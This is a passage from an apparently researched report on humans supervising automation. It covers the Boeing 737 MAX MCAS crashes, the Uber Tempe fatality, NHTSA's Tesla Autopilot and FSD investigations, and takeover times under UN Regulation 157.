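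In March 2016 Boeing proposed to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that MCAS be left out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older model, and the FAA accepted. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without pilot input, that pilots were unlikely to encounter it, and that an existing procedure would deal with any malfunction. Boeing also decided in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

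### Lion Air 610

The day before the accident, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The crew that flew the aircraft to Jakarta that night was the first to encounter the fault. The captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

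After 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations of the automatic function, the captain moved two cut-out switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned, so he switched the motor off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand with a wheel beside the seats. The captain reported the disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cut-out switches, so the next crew took off without knowing about either.

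Flight 610 left at about 6.20 a.m. As the nose wheel lifted, the captain's stick shaker started. Messages then appeared saying that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return to the airport and got no reply. He asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. The messages correctly indicated a problem with the instruments, but the display did not show that the angle-of-attack sensors were giving different readings or that software was about to move the stabiliser.

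Boeing had intended every MAX to have an alert that showed when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. By mistake, the delivered software activated it only for airlines that bought an optional indicator. About 20 per cent did, but Lion Air did not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, judged that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. KNKT concluded that the missing alert made the fault harder for pilots and mechanics to diagnose. The alert would have been of limited help, however, because its procedure contained no action for the crew to take.

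About two minutes into the flight, the crew finished retracting the flaps, and MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps to be extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not act with the flaps extended, so the crew had found a remedy, but they had no way of knowing it. They retracted the flaps about two minutes later, with no discussion recorded, and MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes.

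While the captain countered each activation with nose-up trim, the first officer searched for the checklist for unreliable airspeed. He first told the captain there wasn't one, then found it and read it aloud between calls from air traffic control, which kept giving the aircraft new headings. That checklist matched the alerts, but the instruction to use the cut-out switches appeared only in the checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The symptoms didn't obviously fit that one, because a runaway is typically continuous, whereas this movement stopped whenever the captain trimmed and began again some seconds later. The trim wheel turns audibly when the stabiliser moves, but KNKT thought the noise of the stick shaker might have drowned it out.

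KNKT identified three ways the crew could have kept control. They could have used the cut-out switches, held the trim switches long enough to return the aircraft to neutral trim each time, or stopped trimming altogether, because their own trim inputs reset MCAS. A pilot who did not know how MCAS worked would be unlikely to try the third. The captain was more or less doing the second. He may have learned by feel how much trim the aircraft needed, but he did not know what he was counteracting when he handed over control just before 6.31.

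Most of the first officer's trim inputs lasted only one or two seconds. In under a minute, the trim setting fell from 5.4 units to 0.3, far towards nose-down. The first officer told the captain that the aircraft was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK. The pull on the column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the 75 pounds that regulations allow, and the first officer could no longer hold the nose up.

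### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The second crew had more information. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and on 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the cut-out switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Regulators, including Ethiopia's, required airlines to pass on these instructions but not to provide formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

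Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. The NTSB believes that an object, most likely a bird, knocked off the left sensor's vane, and complains that Ethiopia's final report omitted the evidence. The crew got the same stick shaker and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings as the Lion Air pilots, plus a general caution light.

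After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain trimmed back only part of that movement. Five seconds after he released the trim switches, MCAS acted again. This time he reversed the whole movement, but part of the first one remained. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and used them, as the directive required.

The switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the motor that the pilots could have used to remove the remaining nose-down trim. The crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, and could move the stabiliser only by turning the trim wheel by hand, which takes more force at higher speed. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric nose-up inputs, so somebody had probably switched the motor back on, which also reconnected MCAS. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again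 and the aircraft dived.

The cut-out switches worked as a stop control but left the stabiliser in its current position, so the order of the crew's actions mattered a great deal. In its comments on the Ethiopian investigation, reported by AIN (2022), the NTSB argued that enough electric nose-up trim would have kept the column forces manageable, even with the switches at cut-out.

### How Boeing rated the hazard

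Before the FAA certifies an aircraft, the manufacturer rates each possible malfunction as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the more the manufacturer has to do to prevent the malfunction. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", meaning that it might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

This rating depended on how the pilots would respond. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that they would readily notice the movement and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the column and follow the procedures they had memorised. KNKT adds that Boeing expected a response within three seconds. Car makers make a similar judgement when they rate a malfunction's controllability.

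Because the hazard was rated only "major", the rules did not require Boeing to trace how single faults could cause it, and Boeing could let MCAS depend on one sensor. According to KNKT, a major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 hours, while a hazardous one must be rarer than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors per aircraft, and put the failure rate at about one per million sensor hours. That rate would meet the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one.

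A rate based on one failure is very uncertain. Boeing's longer record for the 737 included 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from faulty sensors, in more than 240 million hours. That is about one per 10 million hours, close to the stricter limit. Bad readings were rare by either count, so the danger depended largely on what pilots would do when one occurred.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but it made the stabiliser move without simulating the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. The test pilots felt the column get heavier, saw the trim wheel turn and noticed the nose drop, but they didn't have to deal with a stick shaker or disagreeing instruments. KNKT found that these tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but never the later 2.5 degrees, and that nobody simulated repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and decided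 that they were no worse than a single one, since pilots would correct each one by trimming.

The flight recorders show that what happened was very different. At the first activation on flight 610, the captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, well within Boeing's assumption. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been moving the stabiliser for ten seconds, and at the second activation he took eight seconds to use them. He was reacting to a heavy column, and how quickly a pilot reacts to a symptom is a poor guide to how long a diagnosis will take. Boeing had taken diagnosis into account in a related analysis of faulty angle-of-attack data, where it rated the effect as hazardous until the crew understood the problem. KNKT thought Boeing should have kept that rating, because it gave crews neither the training nor the guidance they needed to understand the problem.

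In September 2019 the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the assumptions behind the MAX's certification did not match what these crews experienced, with several alarms going off at once. The NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could produce, and to make manufacturers of other airliners do the same where they had assumed that pilots would act immediately and correctly. It also asked for validated methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A joint FAA and industry study had found in 2002 that existing ways of assessing human error were not "very satisfactory".

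A year later, a committee of the US House of Representatives reached a harsher verdict. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the report, the committee blamed production pressure and weak FAA oversight as well as faulty assumptions about pilots' response times. As an example of the weak oversight, KNKT reports that Boeing told the FAA's flight-test staff about the larger stabiliser movement but did not update the safety assessment, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about it.

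### Leveson's control loop

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In her account, a controller, either a person or a computer, acts on a process and receives feedback about the result. To choose the right action, it needs a correct "process model" of the process's current state and how it will respond. For a pilot this is close to situation awareness, but the idea applies equally to software. A controller with a wrong model can take a harmful action, so an accident can happen even when every part works to specification.

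MCAS and the pilots were both moving the same stabiliser. MCAS relied on one sensor and treated a high reading as a high angle of attack. It did not use the other sensor, which could have contradicted that reading. The Lion Air pilots had plenty of feedback, most of it about airspeed, but their process model did not include MCAS. The Ethiopian pilots had received the instructions issued after the first crash, but they may not have known how far out of trim they still were or how hard the trim wheel would be to turn at their speed.

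Leveson turned the model into a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, they identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe, then look for reasons a controller might take it anyway. The two flights include an example of each kind of unsafe action STPA looks for.

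| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take it when it is needed | The crew of flight 610 never used the cut-out switches |
| The controller takes it when it causes danger | MCAS pushed the nose down at a normal angle of attack |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The Ethiopian crew disconnected the motor before trimming the nose fully back up |
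| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The Lion Air first officer released the trim switches after a second or two |

STPA needs no failure rates, and it requires analysts to ask why a competent pilot might do the wrong thing. It still depends on their judgement. People at Boeing thought of repeated activations and dismissed them. A team using STPA could have done the same, although the method would have prompted the team to work out what the pilots would see and believe.

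Leveson's loops also include organisations. A flight crew uses the airline's maintenance log to give feedback to the mechanics and the next crew, and the feedback given on the night before the Lion Air crash was incomplete. An extract from KNKT's findings published by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists this among the contributing factors.

### Changes before the aircraft returned to service

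Regulators grounded the MAX after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 but required changes to both the aircraft and how airlines used it.

| Change | Design or use |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree | Design |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high | Design |
| MCAS cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column alone | Design |
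| The alert for disagreeing sensors works on every aircraft | Design |
| Boeing changed the routing of some stabiliser wiring | Design |
| Pilots have revised checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser | Use |
| Pilots train in a simulator before flying the MAX | Use |
| Airlines test the sensors and make a check flight before each stored aircraft carries passengers | Use |

Boeing originally assumed that pilots could counter an unwanted activation with the column alone, but after repeated activations they could not. The limit on stabiliser movement is designed to keep the column sufficient even if pilots don't trim perfectly.

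### Would better-trained crews have coped?

Koenig and Krisher of the Associated Press reported that, after the crashes, Boeing said the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. Some evidence supports this. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, although they knew nothing about MCAS. KNKT also found that flight 610's crew had shown weaknesses in manual flying, using checklists and communicating with each other, all of which had appeared in their earlier training.

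Investigators disagreed more sharply about flight 302. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to MCAS acting on a false reading, and thought the crew could not have recovered without a suitable procedure or training, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The NTSB replied that the procedures available at the time would have allowed the crew to recover. Flightradar24 reports that the NTSB wanted the probable cause to include the airline's failure to prepare its crews, and that France's investigators also pointed to the crew's actions. Ethiopia left the American comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself.

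Neither side is entirely disinterested. The NTSB represents the country that built and certified the aircraft, while the Ethiopian bureau belongs to the transport ministry of the country whose airline flew it. The NTSB still seems right about electric trim, since the captain could have used it to remove the nose-down trim before the crew switched off the trim motor. But he had only seconds to see why that mattered, with the control column shaking and his instruments giving conflicting readings, and he had received written instructions but no formal training in them.

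The NTSB's two positions are compatible. A better-prepared crew might well have saved flight 302, and Boeing was still wrong to base its design on an untested assumption about what crews would do. KNKT noted that the people who test aircraft try to respond as an average crew would but usually know far more about the design. It asked the FAA and manufacturers to reconsider what an average crew knows.

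The crew that landed safely in Jakarta is the best evidence that pilots could handle the fault, but even they took 3 minutes 40 seconds to find the solution. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

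## Drivers supervising automation: the Tempe crash and Tesla's Autopilot

A car with partial automation steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but its driver has to keep watching the road and take over whenever the car gets something wrong. SAE International, an engineering body, calls this Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The driver may stop watching only from Level 3 upwards, under set conditions. A Level 2 driver has the job Bainbridge described, watching a machine that rarely fails, but has much less training than a plant operator and usually only a few seconds to act.

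Uber's test car in Tempe, Arizona, does not quite fit the scale. Uber meant it to drive a mapped route without help, but the software was unfinished, so the company put an operator in the driver's seat to do what a Level 2 driver does. Developers of driving software rely on machine learning, which neither the Patriot nor MCAS used.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's modified Volvos struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and video from a camera that faced the operator.

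| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and labels her a vehicle | |
| 5.2 | Labels her an unknown object that is standing still | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown", and predicts that she will stay put or travel along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, again outside the car's path | |
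| 1.5 | Labels her unknown, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, can no longer steer round her, and begins a one-second delay | |
| 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). It had slowed a little because its route included a right turn ahead. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

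### Why the car did not brake

The software detected the woman early enough but never identified her as crossing the road. It predicted an object's path from the object's past positions and a typical goal for that type of object, such as driving along a lane. Whenever the software reclassified her as a different type of object, it discarded her past positions and treated her as a new object, either stationary or part of the traffic in the next lane. Uber had also not included crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

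Uber had built the one-second delay into emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. During the delay the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the car braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

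The delay probably mattered less than the changing labels, though it is the most startling part of the design. Under Uber's limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted strength, and the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking at once within those limits would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph.

Volvo had built the car with collision warning and emergency braking systems that could both detect pedestrians. Uber disabled them whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. The car would have missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at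 less than 10 mph in the other three.

Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an obvious interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British test centre, supported Volvo's result by driving a standard car of the same model at a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. After the Tempe crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, so it could have kept this protection before the crash too.

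### One operator and a camera few people checked

Uber required its operators to watch the road with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. This operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. On the previous lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

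The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. A driver who noticed the woman while still in the bend would have had up to 3.5 seconds to do so. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. Even so, this was little time for someone who had already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode.

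The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning poor monitoring of a system that usually works. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The term may be a little generous to her, since streaming a show is more deliberate than letting attention wander. But Uber could have expected some of its 254 operators in Tempe to behave this way, because it had already caught 18 breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

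Uber found those cases in video from the cameras facing the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then removed that employee, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for the logging. The driver had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet, and nobody sat beside her to notice a hazard or object to her using a phone.

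Uber had also used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks. The company knew about the hazard but did not design its software to handle it. It relied on the operator in a situation that the car could not handle, and had few ways of knowing whether she was watching.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

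When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and capped speed at 25 mph. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. The software now kept an object's past positions when its label changed and no longer delayed emergency braking. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

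### Autopilot and the steering-wheel check

Uber employed its operators and could have watched them more closely. People who buy a car supervise its automation alone, so the manufacturer has to build in features that keep them attentive.

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. For years it monitored drivers mainly by measuring the turning force their hands applied to the steering wheel, and warned them if it measured none for a while. Drivers can rest a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, so this check cannot confirm that they are watching the road.

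The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after several Teslas had run into emergency vehicles parked on freeways. When it expanded the investigation in 2022, it reported that the emergency scenes had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact, and that Autopilot had typically stopped controlling the car less than one second before impact.

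NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as inadequate data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot not being in use. They sorted the other 467 as follows.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
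| The Tesla left a slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the Tesla left the road | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a longer account of the analysis, reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In a wider set of 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. Many of these drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention check.

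The accidental switch-offs came from a different design choice. Autosteer resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and if they pushed hard enough, it switched off while the cruise control kept running. A driver could then believe that the car was still steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested paused when the driver steered and resumed afterwards, so drivers could adjust the steering without switching the system off. NHTSA also thought the name "Autopilot" might lead people to trust the system too much, whereas competitors used words such as "assist".

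NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier, with a system that did much of the driving but only weakly checked whether the driver was paying attention. The crash data support the finding about weak checks well, but they cannot show how often drivers on Autopilot stop watching, because a driver who looks up and brakes in time is not in the sample. The data also do not show whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police. Tesla's published crash rates usually rely on the same narrow measure. NHTSA therefore based its finding on how the crashes happened rather than on a simple comparison of rates.

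### The 2023 recall and its remedy

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, covering every model it had produced with Autopilot. In its filing it accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update, sent over the internet, that made warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers switched Autosteer on, used it away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. Teslarati also quotes a measure under which drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were in charge would eventually lose the use of Autosteer.

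On the day it closed its investigation, NHTSA opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that had received the update. It also reports that part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough* says the agency also wanted to know why Tesla had left later, apparently related updates out of the recall. The 20 crashes do not by themselves prove that the remedy failed, since even an effective remedy would not prevent every crash.

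PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that, in tests with the camera inside the car covered, NHTSA could find no difference between the updated and older software in when the warnings began. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counted 2,007,492 cars that had received the update by January 2026, nearly 99 per cent of the total. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update keeps drivers attentive.

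### Cameras that watch the driver

A driver-monitoring camera films the driver's face, and software estimates from the head, eyes and eyelids whether the driver is looking at the road. If the driver looks away for too long, the car warns them and may then slow down or withdraw the assistance. The camera comes closer to measuring attention than a steering-wheel sensor does. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

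Drivers can defeat cameras too. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese news report, describes a letter from Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, to the US transport secretary. NBC News had found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, and Krishnamoorthi argued that the cars' driver monitoring did not work well enough. Some owners had found simple ways round the monitoring. Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that some Teslas show when they detect drowsiness, which tells drivers to stay focused while using the self-driving software. He thought a tired driver might take this as advice to switch the software on.

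The videos show that monitoring can fail badly, but people post the startling cases, so nobody can tell from them how often a warning gets a driver to look back at the road in time. Uber's chime adds little evidence, because the NTSB welcomed it as a first step but did not measure its effect.

Even an accurate camera records only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a lorry without realising that the car will not brake for it. To find out whether monitoring keeps drivers ready to act, researchers would need to compare how drivers with and without it respond to an unexpected failure, preferably after months of uneventful driving. NHTSA's crash analysis supports the narrower conclusion that the steering-wheel check was not enough.

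### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla also offers a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can follow a route, make turns and change lanes, but the driver must still supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million cars with FSD after reports that some had run red lights or moved into oncoming lanes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua (新华社), in *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), put the total at 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. It is hard for a driver to judge whether to intervene as the car approaches a red light, because a car that will stop late looks at first much like one that won't stop.

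Another investigation concerns sun glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026, by which time it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. The upgraded investigation covers 3.2 million cars. NHTSA (2026) describes the suspected defect as a failure to detect that visibility has deteriorated and to warn the driver appropriately. The agency says it will assess whether FSD alerts the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (quoted in The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Escalates Investigation into Tesla’s Full Self-Driving-Related Crashes*). Checks on the driver's attention can't make up for a late warning if the driver has had no other sign that the cameras aren't working well.

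On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 struck a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using driver assistance. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) says NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

NHTSA learns of many crashes through an order that requires manufacturers to report them. It has revised the order, which still covers Level 2 systems, to reduce what it calls unnecessary burdens while keeping the safety benefits. Whether the revision weakens oversight depends on which crashes companies no longer have to report or may report in less detail.

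### Who is responsible when the driver looks away?

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

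Tesla has appealed. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports its argument that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car. Tesla also says more generally that Autopilot and FSD are not self-driving systems and require active supervision. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving.

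Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo reply that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). NHTSA, writing about Autopilot in general, likewise found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and said this gap led to foreseeable misuse.

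Tesla is right that McGee was reckless, and the jury assigned the company less than half of the blame. But a design can be defective even when it comes with a warning. If a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will ignore the warning, and could reasonably do more to keep them attentive or to limit where the system works, relying on the warning is a design choice. Boeing made a similar choice when it counted on pilots to respond correctly within seconds. Tesla's recall filing makes its position harder to defend, although the filing came four years after this crash and doesn't prove what caused the crash.

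The parties also disagree about how large awards affect safety. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to cancel the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. Curley (2026) reports in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagrees, arguing that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products. The attorneys general would have a stronger case if Autopilot prevented more serious crashes than it caused, but Tesla's crash data are too incomplete to establish that.

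A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in a state senate committee in March 2026. Its sponsor can reintroduce it next session.

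## Handing control back: takeover requests in cars and remote help for driverless taxis

The test operator in Tempe and the drivers using Autopilot had to watch the road constantly, and often they didn't. Conditional automation, Level 3 on SAE's scale, removes that duty. While the system is operating within its set conditions, the driver may read or watch a film. When the car approaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, and the driver has to resume driving.

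Alexander Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, quotes SAE's requirement that the driver be "receptive to a request to intervene" and respond "in a timely manner". A Level 3 driver may therefore look away but not fall asleep. The requirement doesn't specify how many seconds count as timely. Like Bainbridge's operator called to the controls by an alarm, the driver first has to work out what is happening, but has only seconds to do so in a car moving at speed.

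### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets the main international rules for these cars in *UN Regulation No. 157*, which covers the approval of automated lane-keeping systems. Countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals. The first version took effect on 22 January 2021 and covered highway systems at up to 60 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal-risk manoeuvres (GlobalAutoRegs, 2022).

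A handover under the regulation goes like this:

1. The car detects that it is approaching its limits and issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The car keeps driving. If the driver was using a built-in screen for something else, the car suspends it.
2. The car waits for the driver to take over. Unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds.
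3. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which means that it slows down with its hazard lights on and comes to a stop.

In the 10 seconds a car waits for its driver to respond, it travels 167 metres at 60 km/h and 361 metres at 130 km/h. If the driver doesn't respond and the car then brakes gently, at 4 metres per second squared, it needs another 35 metres to stop from the lower speed and 163 metres from the higher one. The total distance is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and about 520 metres at 130 km/h.

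Takeover requests suit problems the car can predict that far ahead, such as the end of a motorway shown on its map or roadworks reported by a traffic service. But a tyre lying in the lane is hard to detect from half a kilometre away, especially behind a lorry. The car has to brake or steer for that sort of hazard by itself, because a takeover request would come too late.

A minimal-risk manoeuvre still carries some risk. A car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it, and a driver who wakes up there faces a harder task than the takeover he missed. A car that can change lanes can at least try to reach the hard shoulder.

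UNECE notes that the rule on screens does not cover national rules on what drivers may do while the system is on. The regulation therefore deals with control by design and leaves control in use to each country's traffic law. Great Britain also publishes its own list of vehicles that count as self-driving, in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. A carmaker with an approved system may therefore still need a country's permission before its customers can look away from the road.

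### How long drivers take

Most early experiments on takeovers put a hazard in the road and measured how fast people reacted. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) measured how long a routine handover takes, such as when the car nears its exit. They put 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a driving simulator built from a Jaguar and had them travel at 70 mph on a three-lane highway in moderate traffic. The participants monitored the system during one drive and read *National Geographic* during another. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a symbol and a computer-generated voice signalled either that they should resume control or that automation was available again. Each person took over about a dozen times per drive.

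Drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take back control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). At 70 mph, the quickest driver would have travelled about 60 metres before taking over, and the slowest about 800. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more.

Some features of the experiment probably made the drivers faster than they would be on the road. They had been away from driving for less than a minute each time, and they soon got used to the request. But nothing was about to go wrong, so they could finish a sentence before taking over. The 25.7-second takeover was also the slowest of roughly 600. The study is good evidence that response times vary enormously when people aren't under pressure, but we can't infer from it how many of these drivers would have been too slow in an emergency.

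*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Comparing conditions within the same experiment showed what makes drivers take over faster or slower.

| Comparison | Average change in mean takeover time |
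|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed instead of alert (few experiments) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| A visual task with the hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| A request with sound instead of a visual signal alone (few experiments) | 1.41 seconds faster |

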